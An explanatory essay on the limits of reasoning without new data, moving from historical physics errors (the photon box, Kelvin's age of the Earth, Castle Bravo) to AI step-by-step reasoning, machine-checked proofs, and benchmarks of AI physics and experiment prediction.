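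In 1912 Einstein imagined measuring a spinning disk with short rods. Rods along the rim move lengthwise and contract, while rods along a spoke don't, so more rods fit around the rim and the circumference is more than π times the diameter. Joseph Petzold proposed in 1919 that the disk is a set of nested rings, each of which contracts, so the circumference should be less than π times the diameter. Vladimir Varićak had already got exactly π, by imagining someone copying marks from the disk onto tracing paper that isn't spinning. Norton replies to Petzold that a rigid ring would shatter if anyone set it spinning, because of the contraction. Petzold had not described how his rings got up to speed, and Varićak's answer seems to apply to the tracing paper rather than the disk.

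### Einstein's photon box

Bohr (1949) recalled that Einstein used a thought experiment at the 1930 Solvay conference to attack the uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics. One form of the principle is that the more precisely an experimenter fixes when something happens, the less precisely they can know the energy involved. Einstein imagined a box of light with a clock inside that briefly opens a shutter and lets out a single photon, a particle of light. The clock gives the time of escape. If the experimenter weighs the box before and after, the loss of mass gives the photon's energy through *E* = *mc*². Nothing seems to limit the precision of either figure. According to *Einstein Defiant* (2004), the physicist Léon Rosenfeld, who was there, remembered Bohr as extremely unhappy for the whole evening.

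Bohr's reply depended on how someone would weigh the box. He imagined it hanging from a spring balance with a pointer. Here Δ*q* is the precision of the pointer reading, Δ*m* is the precision of the weighing, *T* is the time the weighing takes, *g* is the strength of gravity, and *h* is Planck's constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects.

1. If the experimenter knows the box's height to within Δ*q*, its momentum is uncertain by at least about *h*/Δ*q*.
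2. A difference in mass of Δ*m* is noticeable only if the push gravity gives it during the weighing, *Tg*Δ*m*, is greater than that uncertainty. So *h*/Δ*q* < *Tg*Δ*m*.
3. According to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, a clock's rate depends on its height. An uncertainty of Δ*q* in height therefore makes the clock reading uncertain by Δ*T* = *Tg*Δ*q*/*c*².

The second step implies that *Tg*Δ*q* is more than *h*/Δ*m*. Putting this into the third and using Δ*E* = *c*²Δ*m* gives

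$$\Delta T>\frac{h}{c^2\,\Delta m},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta T\,\Delta E>h.$$

Physicists found the error in Einstein's photon-box thought experiment without building the box. Einstein had used one consequence of relativity, that energy has weight, but overlooked another, that gravity affects clocks. As a result, the more precisely the experimenter weighs the box, the less they know about when the photon left.

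Bohr's reply proves less than its reputation suggests. Its first step assumes that the uncertainty principle applies to the box, so it shows only that the principle is self-consistent in this case. An opponent who doubted that the principle holds for large objects would not have to accept the reply. The historian Klein also cautions that the well-known account of these debates is Bohr's own, written nearly two decades later.

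Michael Bishop argues that the photon box refutes the argument view, because Einstein and Bohr ran one thought experiment but got two results, which take two arguments to reconstruct. Norton replies that they ran two similar thought experiments, one with relativistic effects on clocks and one without. That seems right, and it makes the weakness in Einstein's version easy to locate. The instruction "weigh the box" leaves out the details that turned out to matter, even though it sounds complete.

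### Kelvin's age of the Earth

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, made a far more detailed calculation in 1862, and his answer was too small by a factor of more than forty. Rock gets warmer with depth, by about 1 degree Fahrenheit every 50 feet. Kelvin assumed that the Earth began as a solid ball at about 7,000 degrees, roughly the temperature of melting rock as he estimated it, and that it had cooled ever since by conduction alone. In such a body the rise in temperature with depth, *G*, becomes gentler over time in a predictable way. If *T*₀ is the starting temperature and κ measures how quickly heat spreads through rock (Kelvin used 400 square feet per year), the age is

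$$t=\frac{T_0^2}{\pi\kappa G^2}=\frac{7000^2}{\pi\times 400\times(1/50)^2}\approx 98\text{ million years}.$$

Kelvin knew his figures were rough, so he put the Earth's age at anywhere from 20 to 400 million years. By 1897 he had narrowed the range to 20 to 40 million, but the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old.

Kelvin's arithmetic for the Earth's age was correct, but he wrongly assumed that heat moves through the whole Earth only by conduction. In 1895 the engineer John Perry, a former assistant of Kelvin's, pointed out that if the deep interior carries heat better than surface rock does, for instance because it slowly flows, heat from far below keeps the crust warm much longer. Ages of two or three billion years then fit the same measurements. Perry couldn't show that the interior flows, but he showed without new data that Kelvin's answer depended on assuming it doesn't.

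Kelvin's own figures suggest that his ignorance of radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within, mattered less, although people often blame it for his error. In 98 million years, heat spreads through solid rock by only about 60 kilometres, so in a rigid Earth most radioactive heat would still be too deep to affect the surface. The discovery of radioactivity was decisive instead because it allowed geologists to date rocks directly.

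Kelvin's range of 20 to 400 million years accounted for his doubts about temperatures and rock properties, but it couldn't account for a way of moving heat that he had left out. Similarly, an AI system's error bars on electrolyte A can't account for a reaction between the salt and the solvent that the system has overlooked.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons (millions of tons of TNT), according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, but the bomb produced 15 megatons.

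Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, say that the usual explanation is false. The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers knew that lithium-6 produces tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily, but supposedly overlooked the tritium that fast neutrons also produce from lithium-7. This explanation appears both in popular histories and in internal documents at Los Alamos, where Bates and Chadwick work.

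When Los Alamos scientists ran their modern computer codes on Bravo, the lithium-7 reactions added little to the yield. A colleague at Livermore, the other main American weapons laboratory, got similar results with that laboratory's codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other fault in the original calculations, perhaps in how they described materials under extreme pressure, and think the real reason may never be fully understood. The lithium-7 story is easy to believe because knowledge of lithium-7 really was poor at the time. Physicists measure the likelihood of a nuclear reaction by its "cross section", the size of target that a nucleus presents. A paper published on the day of the test gave a cross section of about 50 millibarns for one route from lithium-7 to tritium. By July, Los Alamos estimated 325 millibarns for tritium production, close to the modern value.

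This correction is also a calculation, and nobody will repeat the test to check it. Still, two laboratories' codes agree, which is better evidence than the old explanation had. That explanation rested mainly on the fact that the designers had made a mistake of about the right kind.

The error in the yield also did less harm than people often assume. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, a history for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, report that the test overexposed about 665 island residents to radiation. They conclude that the fallout would have reached the islands even at the expected yield, because a bomb half as powerful makes a cloud almost as high. The designers had also calculated a maximum possible yield, which the actual 15 megatons did not exceed, and the test's organisers based their safety measures on that maximum.

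The fallout forecast failed because the planners assumed most of the debris would rise into the stratosphere, the calm layer of air above the weather. They thought any that came back down would take so long that it would no longer be dangerous. They had some evidence from a 10.4-megaton test in 1952, after which monitors could account for only about 5 percent of the debris and the rest seemed to have stayed up.

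The Bravo planners also added safety margins. They counted 12 hours of fallout instead of 6, included particles down to 70 micrometres instead of 100, and widened the danger zone by 15 degrees on each side instead of 10. But they applied these margins to a column of debris that ended at the base of the stratosphere, and the fallout that reached the islands came from higher up. Harold Plank, who had directed the aircraft sampling the clouds in 1952, had reported possible fallout from the stratosphere eight months before Bravo, but the planners considered this more of an academic question than a safety problem.

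### The calculation that the atmosphere wouldn't burn

Nuclear physicists also made a calculation with far higher stakes, and it turned out to be right. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough heat to fuse more, until the whole atmosphere burned. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Hans Bethe found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation and thought the danger extremely remote. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) notes that physicists therefore couldn't rule out ignition before they exploded the first atomic bomb in July 1945.

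The following year Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote a fuller analysis. They compared how quickly fusion would heat the air with how quickly the hot electrons in it would radiate energy away. They called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor", and the burning could spread only if it fell below 1. Where they lacked data, they assumed something close to the worst. They assumed each fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts, about the most that any likely reaction would release, and in their most pessimistic version they assumed that nuclei fused whenever they touched. Even then the safety factor fell only to about 1.6, at a temperature above 100 billion degrees, while bombs heat the air to a few million degrees.

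They still wanted measurements, and in the early 1950s Alexander Zucker and Harry Reynolds made them at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. According to Y-12, the plant where they worked, Zucker spent about nine months designing and installing a particle accelerator for the purpose. They found that nitrogen nuclei fuse too rarely for ignition to be a credible threat. Wiescher and Langanke report that the measured probability of fusion was lower than Teller and his colleagues had assumed.

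This calculation was easier to get right than Bravo's. The physicists needed to know only that the air would always lose more energy than it gained, not how much energy the nitrogen would release, so they could set each unknown to an unfavorable value and check whether the conclusion still held. A best estimate of a bomb's yield doesn't have that margin for error. The physicists couldn't test their conclusion directly without risking the disaster, but they could measure the most doubtful number in the calculation.

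Using worst-case values in a calculation doesn't account for a process that nobody has thought of. The 1946 report "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" left open a remote possibility that some more complicated kind of burning could keep itself going. The chance that an argument like this is flawed can easily be larger than the tiny risk being calculated.

### How the EPR argument became a measurement

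By 1933, Einstein had found another use for the photon box, as Bohr heard from their friend Paul Ehrenfest. Once the photon has left, the experimenter can either weigh the box again to predict the photon's energy or read the clock to predict when the photon will arrive. Neither measurement touches the photon, so it seems to have had a definite energy and a definite arrival time all along, although quantum mechanics can't describe both at once.

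In 1935 Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen (EPR) published a general form of this argument. They reasoned that if we can predict a quantity with certainty without disturbing the system, then something real in the system corresponds to it. In the simple version in Scientific American's *Lost in Thought*, a particle with no spin breaks into two particles that fly apart. Measuring either particle's spin along any axis gives "up" or "down", and measuring both along the same axis gives opposite results. Einstein rejected the idea that measuring one particle could instantly change the other, so he concluded that the results were fixed in advance by "hidden variables" missing from quantum mechanics.

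Bohr replied that EPR's criterion of reality was ambiguous. He and Einstein could not settle the dispute by experiment because, as Bohr noted about the photon box, Einstein also expected every measurement to match the predictions of quantum mechanics.

In 1964 the physicist John Bell found a place where the two views predict different numbers. A simplified version of his theorem uses three axes, 120 degrees apart. Suppose each particle carries a fixed instruction, up or down, for every axis, and its partner carries the opposite instructions. There are three axes and only two possible instructions, so at least two of the axes must have the same one. Now measure the two particles along different axes chosen at random. The results are opposite whenever the first particle has the same instruction for both of those axes. This is true of at least one of the three possible pairs of axes, so

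$$P(\text{opposite results})\ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

Quantum mechanics gives cos²(60°), which is 1/4. No set of instructions, however ingenious, can produce so few opposite results.

Physicists have run tests of this kind since the 1970s, and the results have repeatedly agreed with quantum mechanics. In 2015, several groups each closed the two best-known loopholes in a single experiment. Scientific American sums up the outcome as showing that Einstein was wrong, which is fair if it refers to his belief in "local" hidden variables. The experiments rule these out, where "local" means that what happens to one particle can't immediately affect the other. Theories in which distant particles do affect each other immediately can still have hidden variables.

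EPR were right that quantum mechanics conflicts with a very natural picture of the world. The premise that failed, locality, was one that hardly anyone had reason to doubt, and more careful reasoning could not have shown in 1935 that it was false. But the measurement would have been useless without Bell's reasoning, because nobody would have known which angles to compare. When two arguments disagree, it often helps to look for a quantity on which they predict different values before trying to decide which argument is better.

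### Which mistakes could more reasoning have caught?

| Cause | Case | What went wrong | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False tacit premise | Rod and slot | The two views are not symmetrical | Reasoning |
| False tacit premise | EPR | Nature is not local in the way EPR assumed | Data, once Bell had found the test |
| Missing mechanism | Kelvin | The Earth's interior flows and carries heat | Reasoning exposed the weak premise, data gave the age |
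| Missing mechanism | Bravo fallout | Dangerous debris falls from the stratosphere | Data |
| Invalid limit | Infinite rotor | The endless series leads to no possible machine | Reasoning |
| Underdescribed situation | Photon box | Einstein didn't say how to weigh the box | Reasoning |
| Underdescribed situation | Nested rings | Petzold didn't say how the rings started spinning | Reasoning |
| Unknown | Bravo yield | Perhaps the description of materials under pressure | Data showed the error but not its cause |

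Some cases could fit in more than one row. For example, the photon box argument also left out a mechanism, the effect of gravity on clocks, although physicists already knew about it.

That difference matters more than the four labels, because more careful reasoning was enough only when somebody already had the missing knowledge, as with the rod, the rotor and the box. An AI system is therefore most likely to find invalid limits and vague descriptions in its own work, since it can fill in details and check extreme cases. False premises and missing mechanisms are harder to find, because an argument can look complete even when it lacks something it needs. Even then, reasoning can identify the assumption that the answer depends on, as Perry did, so we know what to measure.

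We can't infer from these cases how often careful reasoning fails. Historians remember Kelvin and Bravo because the errors were large and the stakes high, but nobody keeps a list of the calculations that engineers get right every day. Eight famous failures could come from twenty attempts or twenty million. The sample of successes is just as selective. The ignition calculation is an extreme example, because if it had been wrong, nobody would have survived to record the failure. To find a failure rate, someone has to choose the questions before knowing the answers, record every prediction and then run all the experiments.

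## What can an AI establish by reasoning alone?

Before measuring how often an AI system's reasoning goes wrong, it helps to ask how much it could establish by reasoning without errors. Learning by thinking is puzzling because thinking brings in no new observations. Lombrozo gives an example from GPT-4, an older language model. Asked whether 420 is 60 percent of 700, the model answered no. It then multiplied 700 by 0.6 to explain its answer, got 420, and corrected itself without receiving any new information.

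Lombrozo's explanation is that a mind can hold information in a form it can't yet use. Someone who rewrites MCMXCIV as 1994 learns no new fact about the number, but can now use the multiplication method taught in school. Reasoning does something similar with premises. Suppose that everyone loves anyone who loves someone, and that Sarah loves Taylor Swift. Then Sarah loves someone, so everyone loves Sarah. That means everyone loves someone, so everyone loves everyone. The two premises already implied this, but few people would notice without working through the steps.

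A mind with unlimited time and memory would draw every such conclusion as soon as it learned the premises. People and AI systems can't do that, and they don't know in advance which conclusions they will need, so they work each one out when a question requires it.

### Why a chain of small steps can beat a direct guess

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, explain how reasoning step by step helps language models. An encyclopedia's page on France usually names the capital, and its page on Paris usually describes the city's climate, but the page on France rarely describes the climate of Paris. A model asked for the climate of France's capital should therefore do better if it first writes down that the capital is Paris.

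The same idea works with probabilities. Suppose a model has read a lot about how salt thickens liquids, and a lot about how thick liquids conduct, but nothing that mentions salt and conductivity together. It has learned (with invented numbers) that a very salty liquid is thick 90 percent of the time, that thick liquids conduct poorly 80 percent of the time, and that thin ones do so 10 percent of the time. Going through thickness, the chance that a very salty liquid conducts poorly is

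$$0.9\times 0.8+0.1\times 0.1=0.73.$$

A model that answers directly has no data on this pair. Prystawski and colleagues found that such a model tends to rely on how common the answer is overall, regardless of the salt content.

They also proved a theorem about a simplified case, in which the variables form a chain and the model has only ever seen neighbouring ones together. What the model learns about each pair of neighbours is a mixture of the true probability and an uninformative guess that treats all answers as equally likely. If *p* is the true probability linking two distant variables and *u* is the uninformative guess, reasoning through the variables in between gives, on average,

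$$\lambda p+(1-\lambda)u,$$

where λ lies between 0 and 1. The direct answer is just *u*. The chain's systematic error is therefore only 1 − λ times as large as the direct answer's, so the chain always wins.

To see whether real language models behave this way, the team trained small ones on artificial worlds of 100 on-off variables. Each training sample showed only a cluster of variables that influence one another, and 25 strongly related pairs never appeared together. The models estimated the relationships in those pairs much more accurately when they generated intermediate variables first. They did about as well with steps they chose themselves as with ideal steps supplied by the researchers. Irrelevant steps didn't help. Reasoning stopped helping when the training samples instead showed variables that had little to do with one another, because the models then had no reliable links to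 chain together.

The method works only if the cause acts entirely through the intermediate step. In a real electrolyte, salt thickens the liquid but also supplies the ions that carry the current, so adding some can improve conductivity. The model's 73 percent could therefore be badly wrong even if every number in the chain was right. Kelvin's arithmetic about the Earth was also right, but he wrongly assumed that heat moved through it only by conduction.

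### What computation adds for a limited observer

Standard information theory seems to imply that calculation can't create information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this looks strange in the case of AlphaZero, a program that started with only the rules of chess and became better than any person by playing against itself, without seeing human games. Because the rules are short, AlphaZero learned almost nothing by the standard measures.

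The standard measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power, for whom the rules already settle what the best moves are. Finzi and colleagues replace this with an observer who has a limited time *T*. They look for the program *P*, among those that run within the limit, that describes some data *X* in the fewest bits. The count includes the length of the program, |*P*|, and the bits needed to fill in whatever it fails to predict:

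$$P^*=\arg\min_P\left\{|P|+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}.$$

The length of the best program is the data's "epiplexity", the amount of structure this observer can learn. The remaining bits measure how much looks random to the same observer.

The researchers tested the idea on rows of 64 cells, each either on or off. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its present state and those of its two neighbours. They ran each rule for 48 steps, then trained language models to predict the last row from the first. With rule 15 the models soon predicted perfectly, because the pattern is simple. With rule 30 they made no progress, and the last row was effectively random to them. With rule 54 they kept improving throughout training, so there was a lot of structure to learn. There are only 256 such rules, all equally short, and each run took the same amount of calculation. Computation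 can evidently produce useful structure, noise or hardly anything, and the length of the rule isn't enough to predict which.

None of this removes an older limit, the data processing inequality. Let *W* be some fact about the world, *X* the data collected about it, and *Y* anything computed from those data alone. Then

$$I(Y;W)\le I(X;W),$$

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A limited observer can certainly gain from computing *Y*, just as someone gains by decoding a message they could already see. But *Y* can't reveal more about *W* than an ideal reader could have got from *X*.

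AlphaZero could learn chess without external data because the rules fully specify the game. Quantum mechanics arguably supplies the rules for an electrolyte, but no computer can solve the equations exactly for a real liquid, and the equations don't tell us which impurities are in a particular bottle.

### When the existing data can't decide

Bayes' rule shows what this limit means for someone choosing between two hypotheses. For hypotheses *H*₁ and *H*₂ and data *D*,

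$$\frac{P(H_1\mid D)}{P(H_2\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid H_1)}{P(D\mid H_2)}\times\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}.$$

The left side is the odds after seeing the data, and the last fraction is the odds before seeing it. If both hypotheses give the data the same probability, the middle fraction is 1 and the odds don't change.

Suppose an agent is 70 percent sure that electrolyte A is stable. The alternative is that its salt slowly attacks the solvent and ruins the battery after a few days of use. The laboratory has measured only fresh liquid, in which a slow reaction wouldn't show yet, so both hypotheses give the readings the same probability, say 0.2. The agent's confidence that A is stable is then

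$$\frac{0.7\times 0.2}{0.7\times 0.2+0.3\times 0.2}=0.7,$$

exactly what it was before. Replacing 0.2 with any other shared value gives the same result, so the agent gains nothing by studying the readings for another hour or another year.

Suppose the agent runs a six-day charging test that a stable electrolyte passes 95 percent of the time and a reactive one only 10 percent. A pass raises the agent's confidence that A is stable from 70 percent to 0.665/0.695, or about 96 percent. A failure lowers it to 0.035/0.305, or about 11 percent. Krenn and Champion describe Bayesian surprise, a measure of how much an observation changes someone's beliefs. On this question, the fresh-liquid readings have a Bayesian surprise of zero, while a failed charging test has a large one.

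Physicists faced a case like this after the Michelson–Morley experiment failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether. As Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts, Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects moving through it shorten by just enough to hide the effect. Einstein's special relativity did without the ether. Both theories predict the observed result, so further reasoning about that result could not show which was right. Most physicists came to prefer Einstein's theory partly because it is simpler. That preference is reasonable when the data fit both theories equally well, but it assumes that simpler theories are more likely to be true before any data are considered.

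Thinking about old data helps when nobody has yet worked out what a hypothesis implies for them. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) describes how Einstein used his new equations of gravity in November 1915 to calculate the orbit of Mercury. The result matched a small oddity that astronomers had known about for decades. The data had favoured Einstein's theory over Newton's all along, but it took a calculation to find that out. Reasoning can also suggest a new hypothesis, or a test for which two hypotheses predict different results, as Bell's reasoning did for quantum mechanics.

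### Machine-checked proofs

Reasoning alone is enough in mathematics, because a theorem concerns only what follows from certain axioms and definitions. By 2026 AI agents were proving important open conjectures, and for some of these a proof checker such as Lean has verified every step. Nobody has to trust the AI's reasoning in those cases, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended question.

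*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lists several of these proofs. One settles the "dying percolation conjecture", which concerns an endless grid of pipes, each open with the same probability. Water poured in at one junction sometimes spreads forever if that probability is above a certain threshold, but never if it is below. The conjecture was that exactly at the threshold, the chance of the water spreading forever is zero in every dimension from two upwards. Simulations could make this plausible but not prove it, because a computer can hold only a finite part of the grid.

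An AI system called Aristotle solved another open problem, number 728 on a list of questions from the mathematician Paul Erdős. Aristotle wrote the proof in Lean, and a separate write-up then explained it to readers. People could therefore be sure the theorem was true before most of them understood why.

The best known of the three concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long asked whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth, and the question was one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that such a flow can stop being smooth, along with a formal version of the proof. The equations allow a "blowup", in which the fluid's speed at some point grows without limit in a finite time.

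### Calculations in theoretical physics

An AI can come close to establishing the answer to a physics calculation by reasoning alone when the question is precise enough. Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists, who could typically solve their own in about a day or less. Each problem has an answer, usually a number, that is easy to check and hard to guess. They gave the problems to five AI agents without hints, once with web access and once without.

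| Agent | Solved with the web | Solved without the web |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra's 49 answers cost an average of about $2.30 per problem. The researchers ran each test only once, so differences of a few problems could be luck. They first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but the specialists then found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra had been right each time. Like *TheoPhysEval*, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), in which experts re-graded older physics tests, reports faulty evaluations and leading models close to full marks.

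The scores barely changed when the agents lost access to the web, although many problems depend on formulas from specialist papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised much of the literature. This fits Lombrozo's account well, since the agents mostly needed to combine information they already had.

Some failures show how multi-step reasoning goes wrong. One problem required adapting a published calculation from five dimensions to four, but two of the weaker agents used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. GLM made a sign error early in a group of linked problems and carried it through the rest, which largely explains why it did worse with web access than without it.

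The team graded only final answers. *PHYRD* (2026), another test of AI systems in theoretical physics, warns that a matching number doesn't by itself show that the argument behind it is valid. That matters more to someone who wants to reuse the argument elsewhere than to someone who needs only the number.

No agent solved the one inverse problem, which required finding the equation that produced a given curve. Chandra and colleagues note that whoever sets such a problem knows something the solver doesn't, and that their solution also plays on the wording of the question. A single odd problem is weak evidence, but inferring a law from its consequences is generally harder than deriving the consequences from the law, because different laws can have the same consequences.

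### Correct derivations and true premises

A derivation can be correct without establishing anything about the world. In one of the 50 problems, the agent has to calculate how often particles called axions would turn into light inside a solid, given the axion's mass and interaction strength. Astra got the right answer, but physicists have never detected an axion, and the answer would be right even if axions don't exist.

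The Navier–Stokes proof has the same limitation. The equations in the prize problem treat a fluid as a continuous substance that can't be compressed. Real water is made of molecules, and it compresses noticeably when it moves at close to the speed of sound. The equations would stop describing water long before it reached infinite speed, so the proof doesn't show that real water will ever do so.

If we know that a conclusion is false, we can work backwards to look for the mistake. The argument about Sarah is valid, but not everyone loves everyone, so one of its premises must be false, and it is easy to see which. We can't do this with an unfamiliar conclusion. Someone who reads that electrolyte A has a conductivity of 12 can't tell from the number whether the assumptions behind it were true.

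Chandra and colleagues write that physicists first build a theory, then choose a question to ask of it, then turn the question into a calculation. The agents excel at the calculation, which comes last. As of October 2026, the agents had not produced a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on their own.

### How much data does a very capable reasoner need?

People disagree about how much a far more capable system could work out from very little data. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, published a story called "That Alien Message", in which flickering stars slowly transmit a series of pictures to Earth and people spend ten years at a time working out what physics could have produced them. Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that human scientists extract only a small part of the information in their data. He adds that a superintelligence watching a falling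 apple through a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame, though perhaps not as the hypothesis it thought most likely.

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal disagrees. The frames would show an apple accelerating downwards, but an apple would look the same inside an accelerating spaceship, or if the ground pulled on everything for reasons unrelated to mass. Two apples falling side by side would look like evidence against Newton, because they don't visibly move towards each other. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, their attraction moves each of them by about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal's own figure is about ten times smaller, because it doesn't divide the force by the apple's mass.) A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and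 a cage to keep out the wind to measure such a tiny attraction.

The blogger also tricks readers by opening the essay with pictures of an apple and some grass and inviting them to consider how a superintelligence might deduce general relativity from them. Both pictures come from computer graphics projects whose code contains neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

These are good arguments against the idea that a few frames could make general relativity probable, but Yudkowsky claimed only that the superintelligence would think of the theory. It might, since mathematicians invented curved geometry before physicists had any use for it. But thinking of a theory doesn't show that it is true. Near the Earth's surface, the predictions of Newton and Einstein for a falling apple differ by roughly one part in a billion. Both theories therefore give the webcam frames practically the same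 probability, so by Bayes' rule the frames can't favour either. Similarly, in Yudkowsky's own story, two theories survive the first picture, and people can't decide between them until a new picture arrives ten years later.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, takes a position between these two in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He expects AI to speed up science enormously, but thinks slow experiments and missing data will limit what extra intelligence can achieve. In particle physics, for example, clever people have devised many theories but lack the accelerator data to choose between them. He also expects intelligence to reduce some of these limits over time, for instance by devising faster experiments.

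Amodei's example directly applies the Bayesian limit, and it seems right. It also favours his argument, because particle physicists have already analysed their data with great care. In fields where results are scattered across thousands of papers that nobody has read together, the existing data may settle much more than anyone has noticed. Experiments by Prystawski and colleagues suggest that chains of reasoning help most in such cases.

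Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing an AI system by training it only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (Asia Business Daily, *DeepMind CEO*). He doesn't think it is enough for AI to solve existing conjectures, and wants it to come up with groundbreaking new ones (heise online, *Google DeepMind CEO*). *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) similarly suggests checking whether AI systems can rediscover known breakthroughs.

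The choice of 1911 makes the test easier than it sounds. Einstein had his central idea, that acceleration mimics gravity, in 1907 and published it that year. A system trained on everything up to 1911 would therefore start with that idea and would have to find the equations, which was still very hard. By Zahavy's account, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations by 1913, then dropped them because they wrongly believed that the equations didn't reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. The mistake delayed them by two years. A test of whether an AI could come up with the idea itself would need training data that stops before 1907.

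We would also judge the system's answer with knowledge it lacked. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a rival theory of gravity that was also compatible with special relativity, but in his theory gravity doesn't bend light. Astronomers measured the bending of starlight during the eclipse of 1919. A system with only the knowledge of 1911 might have produced either theory, and we would call one of them a success because of a later observation.

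### Zahavy's argument that language models can't make the jump

Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that current language models could not have invented general relativity. He distinguishes between deduction, induction and abduction. Suppose a certain salt breaks down whenever water gets into an electrolyte. Someone who knows this rule, and knows that water got in, can deduce that the salt has broken down. Someone who has watched many wet samples break down can infer the rule by induction. Someone who knows the rule and finds that the salt has broken down may guess that water got in, which is abduction. Inventing a new rule to explain a surprising result is also abduction.

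His argument then goes by elimination:

1. Einstein can't have reached general relativity by induction, because Newton's theory fitted nearly all the data. Astronomers blamed the one known exception, Mercury's orbit, on an undiscovered planet.
2. He can't have deduced its basic principles, because deduction starts from principles and doesn't supply them.
3. So he needed abduction, and he managed it by imagining what a person would feel while falling from a roof or standing in an accelerating lift.
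4. Language models handle words without any physical experience behind them, so they can't do the same.

Zahavy accepts that a language model could plausibly derive the theory if given Einstein's assumptions. To supply the missing step, he proposes connecting AI systems to "world models", simulated environments that a system can act in. The system could then cut the lift's cable in simulation and see what happens.

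The last step is weak because Einstein's reliance on imagined sensations doesn't show that everyone must rely on them. The lift can also be described in words. Released objects all appear to fall at the same rate in an accelerating lift, and they also fall at the same rate under gravity, so perhaps the two situations are physically the same. If Norton's argument view is right, a reconstruction like this contains everything that justifies the idea, whether or not Einstein found it that way.

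Zahavy also says that Einstein established this principle solely by internal simulation. But in a passage that Zahavy quotes, Einstein refers to the "experimental law" that all bodies fall with the same acceleration. Physicists had by then confirmed the underlying equality of inertial and gravitational mass to about one part in a billion. The thought experiment gave that measurement a new meaning, but without the measurement there would have been little reason to believe Einstein's conclusion.

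Some evidence supports Zahavy. Chandra and colleagues say that agents asked to propose new physics problems tend to dwell on details that people find uninteresting, and are poor at switching to a better question when the original proves too hard. The team admits that these are impressions, and they describe only how agents behave today. *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) describes language models' capacity for abduction as still poorly understood. The claim that they are structurally incapable of it goes well beyond that.

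World models might well help an AI system think of hypotheses, but they are simulations, so they couldn't confirm a new law of nature.

Most research requires much less than discovering a new law. A chemist comparing five electrolytes needs only a good enough estimate, based on regularities others have already found. Nobody can determine by reasoning alone how well existing data can answer such questions, or whether longer reasoning would improve the answers, so researchers have begun comparing AI predictions with the results of real experiments.

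## How well do AI systems predict laboratory and social-science results?

In a promising early comparison from 2024, Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues found that language models did better than human experts on BrainBench, which tests whether they can tell real summaries of neuroscience papers from altered ones. But choosing between two written versions is much easier than producing a prediction, and random guessing is right half the time. In more recent tests, AI systems must produce their own answers, and in some they can spend hours on a question.

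### Ranking real experiments

Science Prediction Universe, which Tu and colleagues released in November 2026, has 116 ranking tasks. They built 100 from 85 recent papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The other 16 come from partner laboratories' unpublished experiments, so no model can have seen the results. In one task, the agent reads descriptions of 13 versions of a copper-catalysed reaction that differ in a single additive, and ranks them by how much product they gave. The score is the rank correlation between the agent's order and the measured one.

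The team tested thirteen agent configurations built on twelve models, using GPT-6 Astra at both medium and maximum reasoning effort. Each agent had web access, a computer with a graphics processor, and up to eight hours per task. The agents weren't allowed to look for the original study, but in 110 of the 1,300 runs on published experiments, their searches turned up something that identified it. Those runs did not score detectably better than the rest.

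On the published experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best average score (0.478), followed by GPT-6 Astra at medium effort (0.431). Qwen3.8 had the worst (0.227). GPT-6 Astra completed all 100 tasks, but Opus 5.5 has scores for only 44 because its provider's safety filter stopped most of its work in chemistry, biology and medicine. The averages adjust for differences in which tasks the agents completed.

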